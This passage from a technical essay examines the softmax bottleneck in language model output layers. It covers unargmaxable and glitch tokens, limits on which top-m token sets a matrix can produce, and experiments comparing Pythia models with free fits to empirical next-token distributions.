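In practice the linear programme was slow for more than 1,000 tokens, so they first run a cheaper search that clears most of the vocabulary. It starts at h = w_t, since a row usually has a high dot product with itself. If some other token i comes first there, the search reflects h in the boundary where t and i tie:

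h ← h − 2 · ((w_t − w_i)·h + b_t − b_i) / |w_t − w_i|² · (w_t − w_i)

After the reflection, t's logit exceeds i's by as much as it fell short before. If another token now has the highest logit, the search reflects h again, up to 2,500 times.

For example, suppose token t has the row (1, 0), another token has the row (2, 2), and there is no bias. At the hidden state h = (1, 0), their logits are 1 and 2, so t loses even though h points along its row. One reflection moves h to (0.6, −0.8), where the logits are 0.6 and −0.4, so t now has the higher logit.

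The search proves that a token can be the most probable by finding a point where it is. It can miss such points, so the linear programme tests the tokens for which the search found none, along with any whose point has a coordinate beyond ±100.

### What the tests found

Grivas and colleagues tested 150 public models in three days on a 12-core processor. Seven were language models, and none of these had an unargmaxable token. Six of the seven were versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa, which fill in blanks, and the other was the smallest GPT-2. The reflection search alone ruled out unargmaxable tokens in all seven, averaging fewer than 1.2 steps per token.

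The other 143 models translate between languages, and 13 of them had unargmaxable tokens.

| Translation models | Tested | Affected | Hidden size d | Output bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 32 | 13 | 512 | Yes |
| Facebook, WMT'19 | 4 | 0 | 1,024 | No |
| Edinburgh, WMT'17 | 82 | 0 | 500 or 512 | Yes |
| Bergamot | 25 | 0 | 256, 512 or 1,024 | Yes |

The affected models had between 1 and 184 such tokens each. Grivas and colleagues excluded tokens with digits or punctuation and tokens from outside the target language's script. Most of the tokens they counted were single characters or odd strings of accented letters. Only two were recognisable word stems: "erecti" in the Bulgarian–English model and "Предварительны", most of the Russian word for "preliminary", in the English–Russian one. Both exist because of quirks in how the tokenizer splits rare or misspelt words. A model that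 can't rank one of these tokens first can often produce the same text from other tokens, so the researchers expect no noticeable effect on translation quality. They didn't test beam search, the usual method in translation. Beam search keeps several candidate sentences at once, so it can use a token that ranks second.

Some of these tokens seem to be unargmaxable only because hidden-state coordinates were limited to ±100. In the Arabic–English model, the reflection search failed on 40 tokens, yet the final count was 184. For at least 144 of them, the search probably found a hidden state that makes the token most probable, but with coordinates beyond the limit. This can happen in a model with a bias, where a token may be the most probable only far from the origin. Grivas and colleagues found that the real hidden states of two models stayed within the limit, so these tokens would never be the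 most probable in practice, even though their rows need not lie inside the hull.

Hidden size alone doesn't predict how hard a model is to check. Bergamot's small student models, trained to imitate larger teachers, were easier to check than the teachers, although the teachers had two to four times as many hidden dimensions. Three Edinburgh models that differed only in their random starting weights needed the linear programme for 8, 3 and 366 tokens. In nearly all models, the tokens that were hard to check were the rare ones.

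With random rows, unargmaxable tokens disappear at a surprisingly small hidden size. Grivas and colleagues drew the coordinates for 10,000 tokens uniformly between −1 and 1, and expect no unargmaxable tokens once d is above about 30. A rough calculation explains why, taking a token's own row as the hidden state. The token's logit is then the row's dot product with itself, which grows in proportion to d. The other tokens' logits scatter around zero, with a standard deviation that grows only as √d. The token's logit is therefore about √d standard deviations above zero, while the largest of V other logits is about √(2 log V) standard deviations above zero. A typical token has the largest logit once d exceeds 2 log V, which is about 18 for 10,000 tokens. For this to hold for every token, d must be somewhat larger.

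The threshold grows only with the logarithm of the vocabulary. For Qwen3.5-4B's 248,320 rows, 2 log V is about 25, far below the model's hidden size of 2,560. If trained rows were like random ones, no current model would be close to having unargmaxable tokens, but trained rows aren't quite like that. Demeter and colleagues found that the rows in their models varied widely in length but pointed in rather similar directions, which lets a token with a long row outscore one with a short row.

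Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, ran the exact test on two more transformers. They were studying models that improve their predictions by looking up similar contexts in the training text, and wanted to know whether the lookup helped by letting trapped tokens become the most probable. It didn't, because neither transformer had any trapped tokens. One of them had a vocabulary of 33,000 and a hidden size of 1,024, or about 32 tokens per coordinate, which is a higher ratio than DeepSeek-V4-Pro's or Kimi K3's but well below Qwen3.5-4B's 97. The test needs only W and the biases, so anyone can run it on a model with public weights. It would be worth running on small models with very large vocabularies.

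### Tokens a model could output but doesn't

In *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, Cooper and Watkins described a set of tokens that make GPT-2 and GPT-3 behave abnormally. For example, when asked to repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp", a model would write a different word. This could be because the tokens' embeddings lie inside the convex hull of the other embeddings, which would prevent them from ever being the most probable. Many of them were close to the average embedding of the whole vocabulary, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it.

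*Explaining SolidGoldMagikarp by looking at it from random directions* tested that explanation on GPT-J, an open model with d = 4,096, by recording which token ranked first in each of 3 million random directions. Of 50,257 tokens, 510 never ranked first, including 85 of the 133 strange tokens on Cooper and Watkins's list. When random rows replaced GPT-J's, every token ranked first at least 16 times.

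This shows that the strange tokens rank first in an unusually small share of directions, but not that they never rank first. A token that ranks first in one direction out of ten million would probably not do so in any of 3 million draws, whereas the reflection search, which starts from the token's own row, might find such a direction in a step or two. The 510 tokens also include 72 of the 93 letters, digits and punctuation marks on an American keyboard. If GPT-J could never rank those first, it would do badly on initials and numbered lists. Finally, the test used the model's token embeddings as the rows of W, which is correct only under weight tying.

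The evidence for GPT-2 conflicts. Grivas and colleagues found no unargmaxable tokens in the smallest version and did not test the larger ones. An informal analysis using a linear programme found several in the smallest version, such as " externalTo". After its author added a bias that the code had left out, all 33 printable tokens on its list for GPT-2 XL, the largest version, were also found to be unargmaxable. But according to a correction notice, the code has a bug and there are probably fewer unargmaxable tokens than the text suggests.

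The two tests also allow different hidden states. GPT-2's output layer has no bias of its own, so the bias in question must come from the offset in the final layer normalisation. With this bias included, whether a token can be the most probable depends on how long the hidden state may be. The informal analysis's published code limited each coordinate to between −1 and 1. This limit can change the result only when there is a bias. A normalised vector has a root mean square of 1, so at least one coordinate falls outside this range unless every coordinate is exactly 1 or −1. If the corrected version kept the limit, it excluded nearly every hidden state GPT-2 can produce.

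Grivas and colleagues' limit of ±100 has the opposite fault, because it includes many hidden states that the normalisation layer cannot output. Their result for the smallest GPT-2 is the more trustworthy of the two as a statement about W, but neither test establishes which tokens the complete model can rank first. Establishing that would require searching exactly the vectors that the normalisation layer can output.

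These tokens don't need to be unargmaxable to behave as they do. Most of them are under-trained, meaning that they hardly ever occurred in the training text. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *SolidGoldMagikarp* suggests how this happens. Some of the strings are the names of Reddit users who posted huge numbers of comments in a forum devoted to counting. The names appeared often enough in the raw data to get their own tokens, but a later filter removed the comments from the training text. *Glitch token catalog – almost a full clear* supports the link with rarity. Its author counted how many of 20,610 files from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages, contained each GPT-2 token, then tested many of the rarest tokens and found that most of them caused the same kind of misbehaviour.

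The training loss explains what happens to such a token's row. Each prediction changes w_t in proportion to

(y_t − p_t) · h

where y_t is 1 if t was the next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that never occurs, y_t is always 0. Training only ever moves its row away from the hidden states that give it some probability, and the push fades as p_t approaches zero. Nothing pulls the row towards any context. The earlier layers, for their part, never get an example in which they should produce a hidden state that puts the token first. Such a hidden state may well exist, but the model has no reason to go there.

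More examples could be enough to make an under-trained token the most probable, since the earlier layers can learn to produce the right hidden state, whereas an unargmaxable token also needs a change to W or the biases. Grivas and colleagues suspect that this distinction is less clear in practice. Training, like their own search, proceeds step by step, so if their search needs thousands of reflections to find a hidden state that makes a token the most probable, a network may also have trouble learning to produce one. They left this hypothesis for future work.

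Some rows should never come first. GPT-J's output has 143 spare rows that correspond to no text, and none of them came first in the 3 million random directions. The padded rows in Qwen3.5's vocabulary also serve no purpose in the output, so ranking one of them first would be a mistake.

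## Which groups and orderings of tokens can come out on top

Almost every token in the models tested so far can rank first for some hidden state. But an output layer that lets every token rank first may still rule out some top-m sets (the m most probable tokens in a context). For example, two particular tokens may never be able to take the first two places together. Such a layer also rules out nearly all complete orderings of the vocabulary.

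### Counting the orderings

In the toy model, D's logit is always the average of the other three. Unless there is a tie, D therefore ranks second or third, and the other three can take the remaining places in any order. So the model can produce 2 × 6 = 12 of the 24 possible orderings of the four tokens.

We can also get this number by counting regions in the plane of hidden states. Any two tokens have equal logits along a line through the origin, and the six pairs give six different lines, which cut the plane into 12 sectors. The ordering stays the same within a sector and changes when h crosses a line, so each sector has its own ordering.

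For larger models without a bias, let Q(n, d) be the number of orderings that n tokens can reach with hidden size d. One more token raises the number to

Q(n + 1, d) = Q(n, d) + n · Q(n, d − 1)

The new token ties with each of the n old ones along a flat boundary with d − 1 dimensions. The old tokens have Q(n, d − 1) orderings on each boundary, so each boundary passes through that many old regions and cuts each of them in two. Two new boundaries never cross inside an old region, because two old tokens tie wherever they cross. Each cut therefore adds exactly one region. In the toy model, A, B and C have 6 orderings. Adding D adds three lines, each of which cuts two of the six regions, so the total rises to 12.

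Grivas and colleagues, who credit the count to a 1967 paper by Thomas Cover, tabulate it for up to ten tokens. For ten tokens the numbers are:

| Hidden size d | Orderings without a bias | Orderings with a bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 46 |
| 2 | 90 | 916 |
| 3 | 1,742 | 10,366 |
| 5 | 128,288 | 342,964 |
| 8 | 2,903,040 | 3,265,920 |
| 9 | 3,628,800 | 3,628,800 |

Ten tokens have 3,628,800 possible orderings. A hidden size of 9 allows all of them, and a hidden size of 5 without a bias allows 3.5%. A bias allows more orderings because the boundaries between orderings no longer all pass through the origin. In the toy model, the bias of 2 that lets D come first raises the number of possible orderings from 12 to 18.

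The values in W affect which orderings are possible. Grivas and colleagues write that they don't affect how many, but this is true only if the rows are in general position, meaning that they have no special alignments. In the alternative toy matrix from the section on rank, the rows for A, B and C lie on one line, so B always comes between A and C. D can go anywhere, so there are 8 possible orderings instead of 12.

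A matrix of GPT-2 small's shape has about 1.26 billion tie boundaries, which can cut a space of 768 dimensions into at most about 10^5,100 regions, each with one ordering of the tokens. The 50,257 tokens have about 10^214,444 orderings, so the matrix can produce almost none of them. But nobody needs a model to put the 40,000th and 40,001st most probable tokens in the right order, and there are only about 10^47 ways to fill the first ten places. The bound on regions is large enough to allow all of those, but it doesn't show whether a particular W does.

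### Pairs on the diagonal of a parallelogram

Suppose that the rows of four tokens satisfy

w_a + w_b = w_c + w_d

These rows are the corners of a parallelogram, with a and b at the ends of one diagonal and c and d at the ends of the other. As with the toy model's equation for D, the log-probabilities must satisfy the same relation as the rows, so in every context

p_a · p_b = p_c · p_d

If a and b were both more probable than c and d, the left side would be larger than the right. So neither {a, b} nor {c, d} can ever be the top-2 set.

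The equation also limits how much probability a and b can have between them. Two numbers with a given product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so p_c + p_d is at least 2√(p_a p_b). All four probabilities add up to at most 1, which leaves

√p_a + √p_b ≤ 1

If a and b are equally probable, each can have at most 25%, for a total of 50%. The total can be a little higher if one is more probable than the other. At a ratio of nine to one, it can reach 62.5%, with 56.25% on one token and 6.25% on the other.

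Chang and McCallum (2022) argue in *Softmax Bottleneck Makes Language Models Unable to Represent Multi-mode Word Distributions* that this happens to real words. In their main example, a jester is deciding whether to bow first to a woman or a king, so the next word should be "woman" or "king". But the rows for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" tend to form a parallelogram, so the midpoint between "woman" and "king" is also near the midpoint between "queen" and "man". A hidden state that gives high logits to both correct words then gives a high logit to a wrong one as well.

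The parallelogram arises because a context that makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" usually makes "woman" more likely relative to "man" by a similar factor. If the two factors were equal in every context, the true probabilities would satisfy the product equation, and the parallelogram would cause no error. It causes errors in the unusual contexts where the choice is between a royal man and a commoner woman.

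We can think of the four words as combinations of two traits, sex and royalty, which the product equation makes independent. The model can fit a context where the next word is "king" or "queen", because royalty is certain and only the sex varies. But if the next word is "king" or "woman" with equal probability, it is male exactly when it is royal, so the traits are not independent. If we ignore the rest of the vocabulary, the moment-matching condition then gives a best fit of 1/4 for each of the four words. This fit has a perplexity of 4, while a model that could express the target would have a perplexity of 2.

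### How exact the parallelogram has to be

Chang and McCallum prove more generally that if the non-zero unembedding rows of a set of tokens are linearly dependent and lie on one side of a hyperplane through the origin, then some subset of these tokens cannot have positive logits that all exceed the logits of the other tokens in the set.

This result restricts the ordering only when the top tokens have positive logits. For example, if d = 1 and two tokens have rows 2 and 1, the theorem correctly implies that the second token never outranks the first with a positive logit. But at h = −1 the logits are −2 and −1, so the second token comes first. Chang and McCallum believe that the top tokens rarely have negative logits in practice. However, the sign of a logit has no effect on the output, since adding the same vector to every row can change the sign without changing any probability. A dependence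 restricts the orderings for every h only if its coefficients have the same sum on both sides, as they do in a parallelogram.

Real rows never satisfy such an equation exactly. Write e for the error, w_a + w_b − w_c − w_d. The product equation becomes

(p_a · p_b) / (p_c · p_d) = exp(e·h)

and an even split can now give a and b a combined probability of at most 1 / (1 + exp(−e·h/2)). Chang and McCallum illustrate their own theorem on near-dependence with an error shorter than 0.01 and a hidden state no longer than 20. In that case e·h is at most 0.2, and the limit is 52.5%, hardly better than before. To give the pair 95%, e·h must be about 5.9, which a hidden state of length 20 can reach only if e is at least 0.29 long. A rather small error is therefore enough to loosen the constraint considerably, provided that h can point along e.

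Chang and McCallum also measured how close sets of rows in trained models are to linear dependence. They divided the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the rows by the average for random sets of words. Related words were closer to dependence than random ones. Larger models didn't consistently have higher ratios. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, had a higher ratio than GPT-2 small for analogy words but a lower one for words with similar rows, and the largest T5 model had lower ratios than the smallest. We can't tell from these ratios alone whether the constraint matters, because that depends on the size of e·h, which also involves the length and direction of the hidden state.

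### Testing it on ambiguous sentences

To test the idea, Chang and McCallum took groups of four words from a standard set of analogies, such as Paris, France, Berlin and Germany, and put two words from each group into templates. One template mentions visits to two places, says the speaker loves one of them more, and breaks off before naming it. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small to predict the last word, which was each of the two equally often. They then tested it on word pairs absent from training. They kept W frozen because otherwise the model would have memorised the training pairs.

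The table gives the test perplexities of an ordinary softmax and a mixture of three softmaxes. The product equation doesn't apply to a mixture, since one softmax can put its probability on "king" and another on "woman".

| Words | Softmax, diagonal pairs | Mixture, diagonal pairs | Softmax, edge pairs | Mixture, edge pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of common countries | 3.30 | 2.18 | 2.42 | 2.26 |
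| Capitals of the world | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.91 | 1.70 |
| Cities and states | 2.25 | 1.85 | 2.26 | 2.04 |
| Family | 2.95 | 2.82 | 2.38 | 2.27 |

Edge pairs, such as Paris and France, are next to each other on the parallelogram and serve as a control. Some values are below 2 because longer names have several tokens, and the later ones are easy to guess from the first. For places, the mixture helps much more with diagonal pairs than with edge pairs, as the theory predicts. For family words, which include "king" and "woman", it hardly helps with either. A more elaborate mixture, which also uses hidden states from earlier positions and layers, lowered the value for diagonal family pairs to 2.52.

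The ordinary softmax does badly on suitably chosen sentences, but an example in the paper makes me doubt that the geometry of W is the whole reason. In the example for Paris and Germany, the fine-tuned softmax gave Paris 0.893, France 0.045 and Germany 0.033, which leaves at most 0.029 for Berlin. If the parallelogram were exact, Paris times Germany would equal France times Berlin, but the first product is at least 22 times the second, so e·h, the log of that ratio, is at least 3.1. With e·h at 3.1, the model could still have split about 83% of the probability evenly between Paris and Germany. Its actual split between them was far more lopsided than the parallelogram required.

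Chang and McCallum got a similar result when they repeated the test with pairs of nouns that don't come from an analogy, such as "militia" and "enemy". The ordinary softmax gave "enemy" 0.860 and "militia" 0.111, although they note that there may be no word between these two. The mixture variant with all their additions gave 0.535 and 0.433. For dissimilar nouns overall, the test perplexity was 1.97 with one softmax and 1.81 with three. They accept that the error term makes the correct answer possible in theory, but say that models may not learn to produce it. Their experiments are good evidence that an ordinary softmax has trouble with two-way choices, but they don't distinguish distributions that W rules out from ones the model failed to learn.

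Ordinary text has fewer of these choices. Chang and McCallum classified a context as having several modes when the tokens closest to the average of the mixture's hidden vectors were clearly less probable than the mixture's actual top tokens. For their full variant, 10% of contexts in OpenWebText and 6% in Wikipedia had several modes. The gain over a single softmax was 3.1 times as large in those contexts as elsewhere in OpenWebText, and 4.6 times as large in Wikipedia. Because there were few such contexts, they accounted for only about a quarter of the total gain, and for less than a tenth with the plain mixture. Most of the improvement must have some other source, or the classification misses many contexts where the choice of tokens is awkward.

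### No matrix allows every large set

A parallelogram depends on the particular rows, so a different W could avoid it, but for larger sets every W has a limit. This limit follows from Radon's theorem, by which we can divide any d + 2 points in d-dimensional space into two groups whose convex hulls overlap.

The proof is short. We look for d + 2 coefficients, not all zero, that add up to zero and whose weighted sum of the points is also zero. That makes d + 1 linear equations in d + 2 unknowns, so a solution exists. The points with positive coefficients form one group and the rest form the other. We move the negative terms to the other side of the equation and divide by the total of the coefficients, and both sides become weighted averages:

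λ_1 w_1 + λ_2 w_2 + … = μ_1 u_1 + μ_2 u_2 + …

Here the w's are rows from one group and the u's are rows from the other. Taking the dot product with h, we find that the λ-weighted average logit of the first group always equals the μ-weighted average logit of the second, so the logits in one group can't all be higher than those in the other.

Unargmaxable tokens and parallelograms are both cases of this. In the toy model, one group is D and the other is A, B and C. In a parallelogram, each group is the two tokens at the ends of a diagonal.

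The smaller of the two groups has at most d/2 + 1 of the d + 2 tokens. If it has fewer than m tokens, we can fill it up to m with tokens from outside both groups. The resulting set can't be the top m, because the smaller group would have to outrank the other group. So with a large vocabulary, no W can put every set of m tokens on top if m is greater than d/2. For GPT-2 small's hidden size of 768, every W has some set of 385 tokens that it can't put on top. An output bias acts like one more coordinate in each row of W, so it raises the limit only to (d + 1)/2.

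The limit is exact, at least on paper. Number the tokens 1 to V and give token t the row (t, t², …, t^d). Its logit is then a polynomial in t whose coefficients are the coordinates of h. To put the tokens s_1, …, s_m on top, we choose h so that, apart from a constant, the logit is

−(t − s_1)² · (t − s_2)² · … · (t − s_m)²

This polynomial is zero for the m chosen tokens and at most −1 for all others. Its degree is 2m, so it works whenever m is at most d/2. The rows would be impractical, because with GPT-2 small's dimensions the largest entry would have more than 3,600 digits.

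### What a random matrix can do

Excluding a few sets of tokens needn't hurt a model that never needs them. In *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, Basri and Jacobs (2026) therefore study how accurately an output layer can represent the probabilities of just the top m tokens. They prove that even a randomly initialised W can do this accurately for rather large m, and their experiments on random and trained matrices support the result. They also derive upper bounds on how many probabilities any trained W can specify. They think their results cast doubt on whether the bottleneck limits large language models much.

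The method is to choose a random set of m tokens, solve for a hidden state that gives them all the same logit, and show that the other tokens very probably have lower logits. For a rough estimate of the sizes involved, let the entries of W be independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1.

1. We ask for w_t·h = 1 for each of the m tokens. Many hidden states satisfy this, and we take the shortest. Its squared length is about m/(d − m).

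2. The other rows have nothing to do with this h, so their logits scatter around zero with a standard deviation equal to the length of h, about √(m/(d − m)).

3. As in the estimate for single tokens, the largest of V such logits is about √(2 ln V) standard deviations above zero.

4. The chosen tokens stay on top as long as this largest logit is below 1, which means

m < d / (1 + 2 ln V)

For Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has d = 4,096 and V = 128,256, the formula gives 167. The next table shows the formula's results for the models from the first section, alongside the limit from Radon's theorem.

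| Model | d / (1 + 2 ln V) | d/2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 34 | 384 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99 | 1,280 |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | 113 | 1,440 |
| Kimi K3 | 287 | 3,584 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 292 | 3,584 |

The middle column gives the size up to which a random W of the same shape allows typical sets, while the last gives the size up to which the best possible W could allow every set. The figures in the middle column are probably too low, because they use only the shortest h that gives the chosen tokens equal logits. Many other choices of h also do this, and we could pick one that lowers the logits of whichever other tokens come closest.

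The tokens in the set don't need equal probabilities. The same method finds an h for any m logits we choose, not just all ones, though a very uneven distribution makes it harder to keep the least likely members above the rest of the vocabulary. The choice of h also determines the other tokens' logits, so their probabilities can be small, but we can't choose each one individually.

Chang and McCallum's argument is compatible with this one. In a random W with thousands of columns, four rows hardly ever come close to forming a parallelogram, so nearly every pair can be the top-2 set. Training moves rows into meaningful patterns, and the pairs this can keep out of the top 2 are those whose rows are related. Basri and Jacobs's experiments with trained matrices are therefore the more relevant half of their evidence. It would also be useful to test the sets of tokens that should rank highest in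 real contexts, because those sets are far from random. The plausible next words in a sentence are often near-synonyms or members of one category, and the words that should rank below them may belong to the same category.

### The price of a small hidden size

These limits on sets don't restrict the length of h. Godey and Artzi prove that without such a restriction, a model with d as small as 2 can give the most probable token its correct probability as precisely as we like, however large the vocabulary is. They take this as a sign that the bottleneck restricts a model's outputs less than it seems to.

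If 50,000 tokens are spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, any of them can rank first. A hidden state of length L that points at token t gives t a logit of L and each neighbour a logit of L · cos(2π/50,000). As L grows from zero, the probability of t rises from 1/50,000 towards 1 and passes through every value in between. L must be very large for this probability to get close to 1, because the neighbours' logits are almost equal to t's.

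The lead over the neighbours, however, is only

L · (1 − cos(2π/50,000)) ≈ 0.0000000079 · L

For a lead of 10 logits, h must have a length L of about 1.3 billion, but a final normalisation layer with gains of 1 would give it a length of only √2. 32-bit floating-point numbers aren't precise enough either, because they are about 0.00000006 apart just below 1. If t is at (1, 0), its neighbour's first coordinate rounds to exactly 1, and the two tokens tie when h points at t.

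The required length quickly becomes manageable as d grows. If the 50,000 tokens have random rows of length 1 with d = 768, and h points along one of them, the closest competitor's cosine with h is about 0.17. The hidden state must then have length 12 to give that token a lead of 10 logits. With gains of 1, GPT-2 small's normalisation would produce a length of nearly 28.

The same is true of larger sets. With d = 4,096, V = 128,256 and random rows of length 1, the shortest-h method can give 50 randomly chosen tokens 99% of the probability, shared equally, using a hidden state of length about 97. Normalisation gives the hidden state a length of 64 before the gains are applied, so gains of about 1.5, or rows about 1.5 times as long, would be enough. In practice, the main benefit of a large hidden size may be that hidden states of realistic length can separate tokens by useful margins.

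### A network that learns a code for top-m sets

A suitable hidden state may exist even if the earlier layers have no simple way to compute it. The post *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* raises this point about Basri and Jacobs's proof, which finds h by inverting a matrix that depends on the chosen tokens. The post's author considers it implausible that a trained network does this, and adds that their paper doesn't claim it does.

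The author trained a small network on a toy task to see what a network might do instead. The input is a sum of vectors, one for each of m randomly chosen tokens, with random positive weights. The network has a single hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. The vocabulary is much larger than the hidden size, and the network must give the m tokens equal probability and all others almost none.

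The trained network resembles a Bloom filter, a data structure that records which items are in a set. Each item has a hash, which is a short list of positions in a row of switches. To add an item, a program turns on the switches at those positions. To check whether an item is in the set, it tests whether all the item's switches are on. Items in the set always pass, while an item outside it passes only if other items happen to have turned on all its switches, an error called a false positive.

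In the network, each token's hash is a pattern of large and small entries in the input weights. The steps are as follows:

1. The input adds up the hashes of the m tokens. Positions that several hashes share, or that belong to a token with a large weight, have higher values.

2. The hidden layer evens out these values, so that every position in any of the hashes ends up at roughly the same level.

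3. W measures how much of each token's own hash is switched on. The m tokens are fully covered, so they tie for the highest logit, and a token with even one uncovered position falls behind.

The entries of the output matrix fell into two groups in the same pattern as those of the input matrix, without exception. The network also made the same kind of errors as a Bloom filter. For most random sets of m tokens, those tokens received nearly all the probability. Occasionally, an extra token whose hash the others covered received about an equal share, and the correct tokens still split the rest evenly. The network also worked with more input tokens than it had seen in training.

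The textbook formula for Bloom filters tells us how large a set this kind of code could handle. To expect δ false positives among V tokens, it needs about

d = m · ln(V/δ) / (ln 2)²

positions. With d = 4,096, V = 128,256 and one false positive in a hundred sets, m is about 120, and each token's hash has about 24 positions. This is in the same range as the estimate of 167 for a random W, although a hidden layer can now compute the code in one step. According to the post, unequal probabilities need little extra, because a network can first put the right set far ahead and then add small adjustments within it. A network trained on that harder task learned the same kind of hidden layer.

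The network is tiny, the task is artificial, and there is no evidence that large language models use Bloom filters. The explanation is also incomplete, because the measured weights account for the rarity of false positives but not for how evenly the network divides the probability among the correct tokens. The task also draws its sets uniformly at random, so the network never encountered related tokens that often appear together, as they do in text.

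## Whether natural text needs more dimensions than models have

A model's loss depends on the distributions that occur in real text, which differ from both distributions over random sets of tokens and those that follow hand-picked sentences about kings and women. The bottleneck almost certainly causes some error on real text, but its practical importance depends on the size of that error.

### The error that W makes unavoidable

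Let q_c be the true next-token distribution in context c, and let f_c be the context's share of all predictions. For a given hidden size d, define

E_d = the smallest possible value of Σ_c f_c · KL(q_c ‖ softmax(W h_c))

where we may choose any W with d columns and a separate hidden state h_c for each context. The KL divergence is the cross-entropy in a context minus the entropy of its true distribution, so E_d is an average number of nats per token. Every model with hidden size d then satisfies

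average loss = average entropy of the text + E_d + remainder

The remainder is never negative, and it is the part of the loss that better hidden states or a better W could remove without a larger d. We can't determine E_d from a model's loss alone, because we don't know the remainder or the entropy of the text.

Contexts with few possible next tokens add very little to E_d. If every context allowed only one next token, two hidden coordinates would be enough, with the rows placed around a circle. The polynomial rows from the previous section allow h to give any group of up to d/2 tokens higher logits than the rest, and to set the logits within the group. Lengthening h in the direction that separates the group then pushes all other probabilities towards zero. So if no context allows more than d/2 next tokens and h can be arbitrarily long, E_d is zero, however many contexts there are. For d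 = 2,560, the limit is 1,280 tokens per context.

No real model could use such extreme rows, but the result shows that the hard targets are broad distributions, in which thousands of tokens have non-negligible probability. In a table by Finlayson and colleagues, for example, GPT-2's top choice after "My name is" is " David", with a probability of only 1.1%, and the token in 1,156th place still has 0.013%.

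### A free fit to 84,000 contexts

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, by Zachary Izzo, is the most direct attempt to measure this error. Izzo used the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and their public training text, the Pile. For each context that occurs in the Pile, the empirical distribution is the fraction of the time that each token comes next. A model that could represent any function of its input would minimize its training loss by reproducing these fractions exactly.

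Most long contexts occur only once, so a plain random sample would have consisted almost entirely of contexts seen once. Izzo therefore grouped contexts by length, from 1 to 64 tokens, and by number of occurrences, and sampled 83,963 contexts from these groups. He then replaced the whole network with a table that gave each context its own freely adjustable vector of 2,560 numbers, the hidden size of Pythia 2.8B. He trained these vectors together with a free W to minimize the cross-entropy with the empirical distributions.

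Izzo compared distributions using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no tokens. The free fit came far closer to the empirical distributions than any trained Pythia model did. He concludes that Yang and colleagues' high-rank hypothesis fails on this sample, and that the models smooth the empirical distributions more than the bottleneck requires.

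As an explanation of Pythia's errors on these contexts, this is strong evidence against the bottleneck. The fit doesn't even have to be the best possible one, because any good fit proves that a suitable W and suitable hidden states exist. The largest Pythia model has a hidden size of 5,120, twice as many dimensions as the fit, and it still does worse. (Its developers didn't specify the starting weights of the two largest models correctly, so these may be weaker than they should be, but the smaller ones also lose clearly to the free fit.)

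It is much weaker evidence about language in general. The table has about 215 million free numbers for the hidden states and nearly 130 million more for W. Many targets are also easy to match, for the reason given above. A context that occurs fewer than 1,000 times must have fewer than 1,000 different next tokens, and this is true of 31,999 of the contexts, or 38%. In principle, one W with 2,560 columns could match all of these, whatever the text was about. Half the targets have an entropy of 0.24 nats or less, about that of a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 93.5% and 6.5%. The mean entropy is 1.59 nats, so the sample also includes much broader distributions.

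For rare contexts, the empirical distribution is also a poor estimate of the true one. The words "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occur once in the Pile, so their empirical distribution assigns probability 1 to the token that came next. The largest Pythia model's distance from this target rounds to 1.00, but that is weak evidence of a flaw in the model. Among the tenth of contexts where that model is furthest from its target, the median context occurs twice. Some of the free fit's advantage therefore comes from memorizing chance continuations, which a good model should not do.

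Izzo acknowledges that the fit covers only 84,000 contexts, while Pythia makes about 300 billion predictions during training. He replies that the 84,000 contexts occur about 254 billion times in total. But repeated occurrences only make a target more precise. They don't add distributions for W to fit, and the bottleneck arises because one W must work for every context. At least 94% of the occurrences come from the 8,444 contexts that occur a million times or more, and over three quarters of those contexts are only one or two tokens long. Izzo leaves open whether the fit would stay this good on a larger sample.

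One test would be to freeze the fitted W and fit only the hidden states of new contexts. With W fixed, this is a convex problem for each context, so a poor fit couldn't be due to the optimizer missing the best hidden state. If the errors stayed small for frequent contexts with broad distributions, W would have captured something general about the text.

Those are also the contexts that trained models fit worst. Among contexts with at least 10,000 occurrences, the rank correlation between the target's entropy and the largest model's distance from the target was 0.81. For example, a fragment of Java code that declares a private text variable occurs 14,151 times. The target distribution has an entropy of 5.74 nats and the model's has 6.91, and the distance between the two distributions is 0.79. The best fit under a bottleneck is also always more spread out than its target, so the model's error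 looks like one a bottleneck would produce.

However, among the frequent contexts with high entropy, the largest model did better on longer ones, with a correlation of −0.70 between length and distance. The model uses the same W for short and long contexts, so W alone doesn't readily explain this. Training may put little weight on short contexts, since only one prediction in each window of 2,048 tokens has to rely on a single token of context. Izzo suggests a similar explanation for the shortest contexts, and suggests that the effect of length comes from the transformer's architecture.

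### Output heads with a limited rank

Two years earlier, a different experiment seemed to show that small models do have too few dimensions. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, froze several Pythia models and Llama-7B and trained new output layers for them on about 150 million tokens of the Pile. Each new layer had the form W = AB, where B compresses the hidden state to r numbers and A computes the logits from them, so the rank of W is at most r. Perplexity became noticeably worse once r fell below about 1,000, whatever the size of the model. GPT-2 small and the Pythia models with up to 160 million parameters have hidden sizes below 1,000.

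This threshold probably overestimates how many dimensions natural text needs. The frozen networks were trained with a full-rank W. The matrix B can discard directions from their hidden states, but it can't change the earlier layers, which might have packed the useful information into fewer directions if they had been trained with a narrow output layer from the start. The experiment therefore gives an upper bound on the loss that is unavoidable with r dimensions.

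Llama-7B has a hidden size of 4,096, but reducing the rank of its output layer to around 1,000 raised its perplexity only slightly. The other 3,000 or so dimensions may contribute to the output, but they hardly affect the average loss for a model of this ability. A better model might make more use of them.

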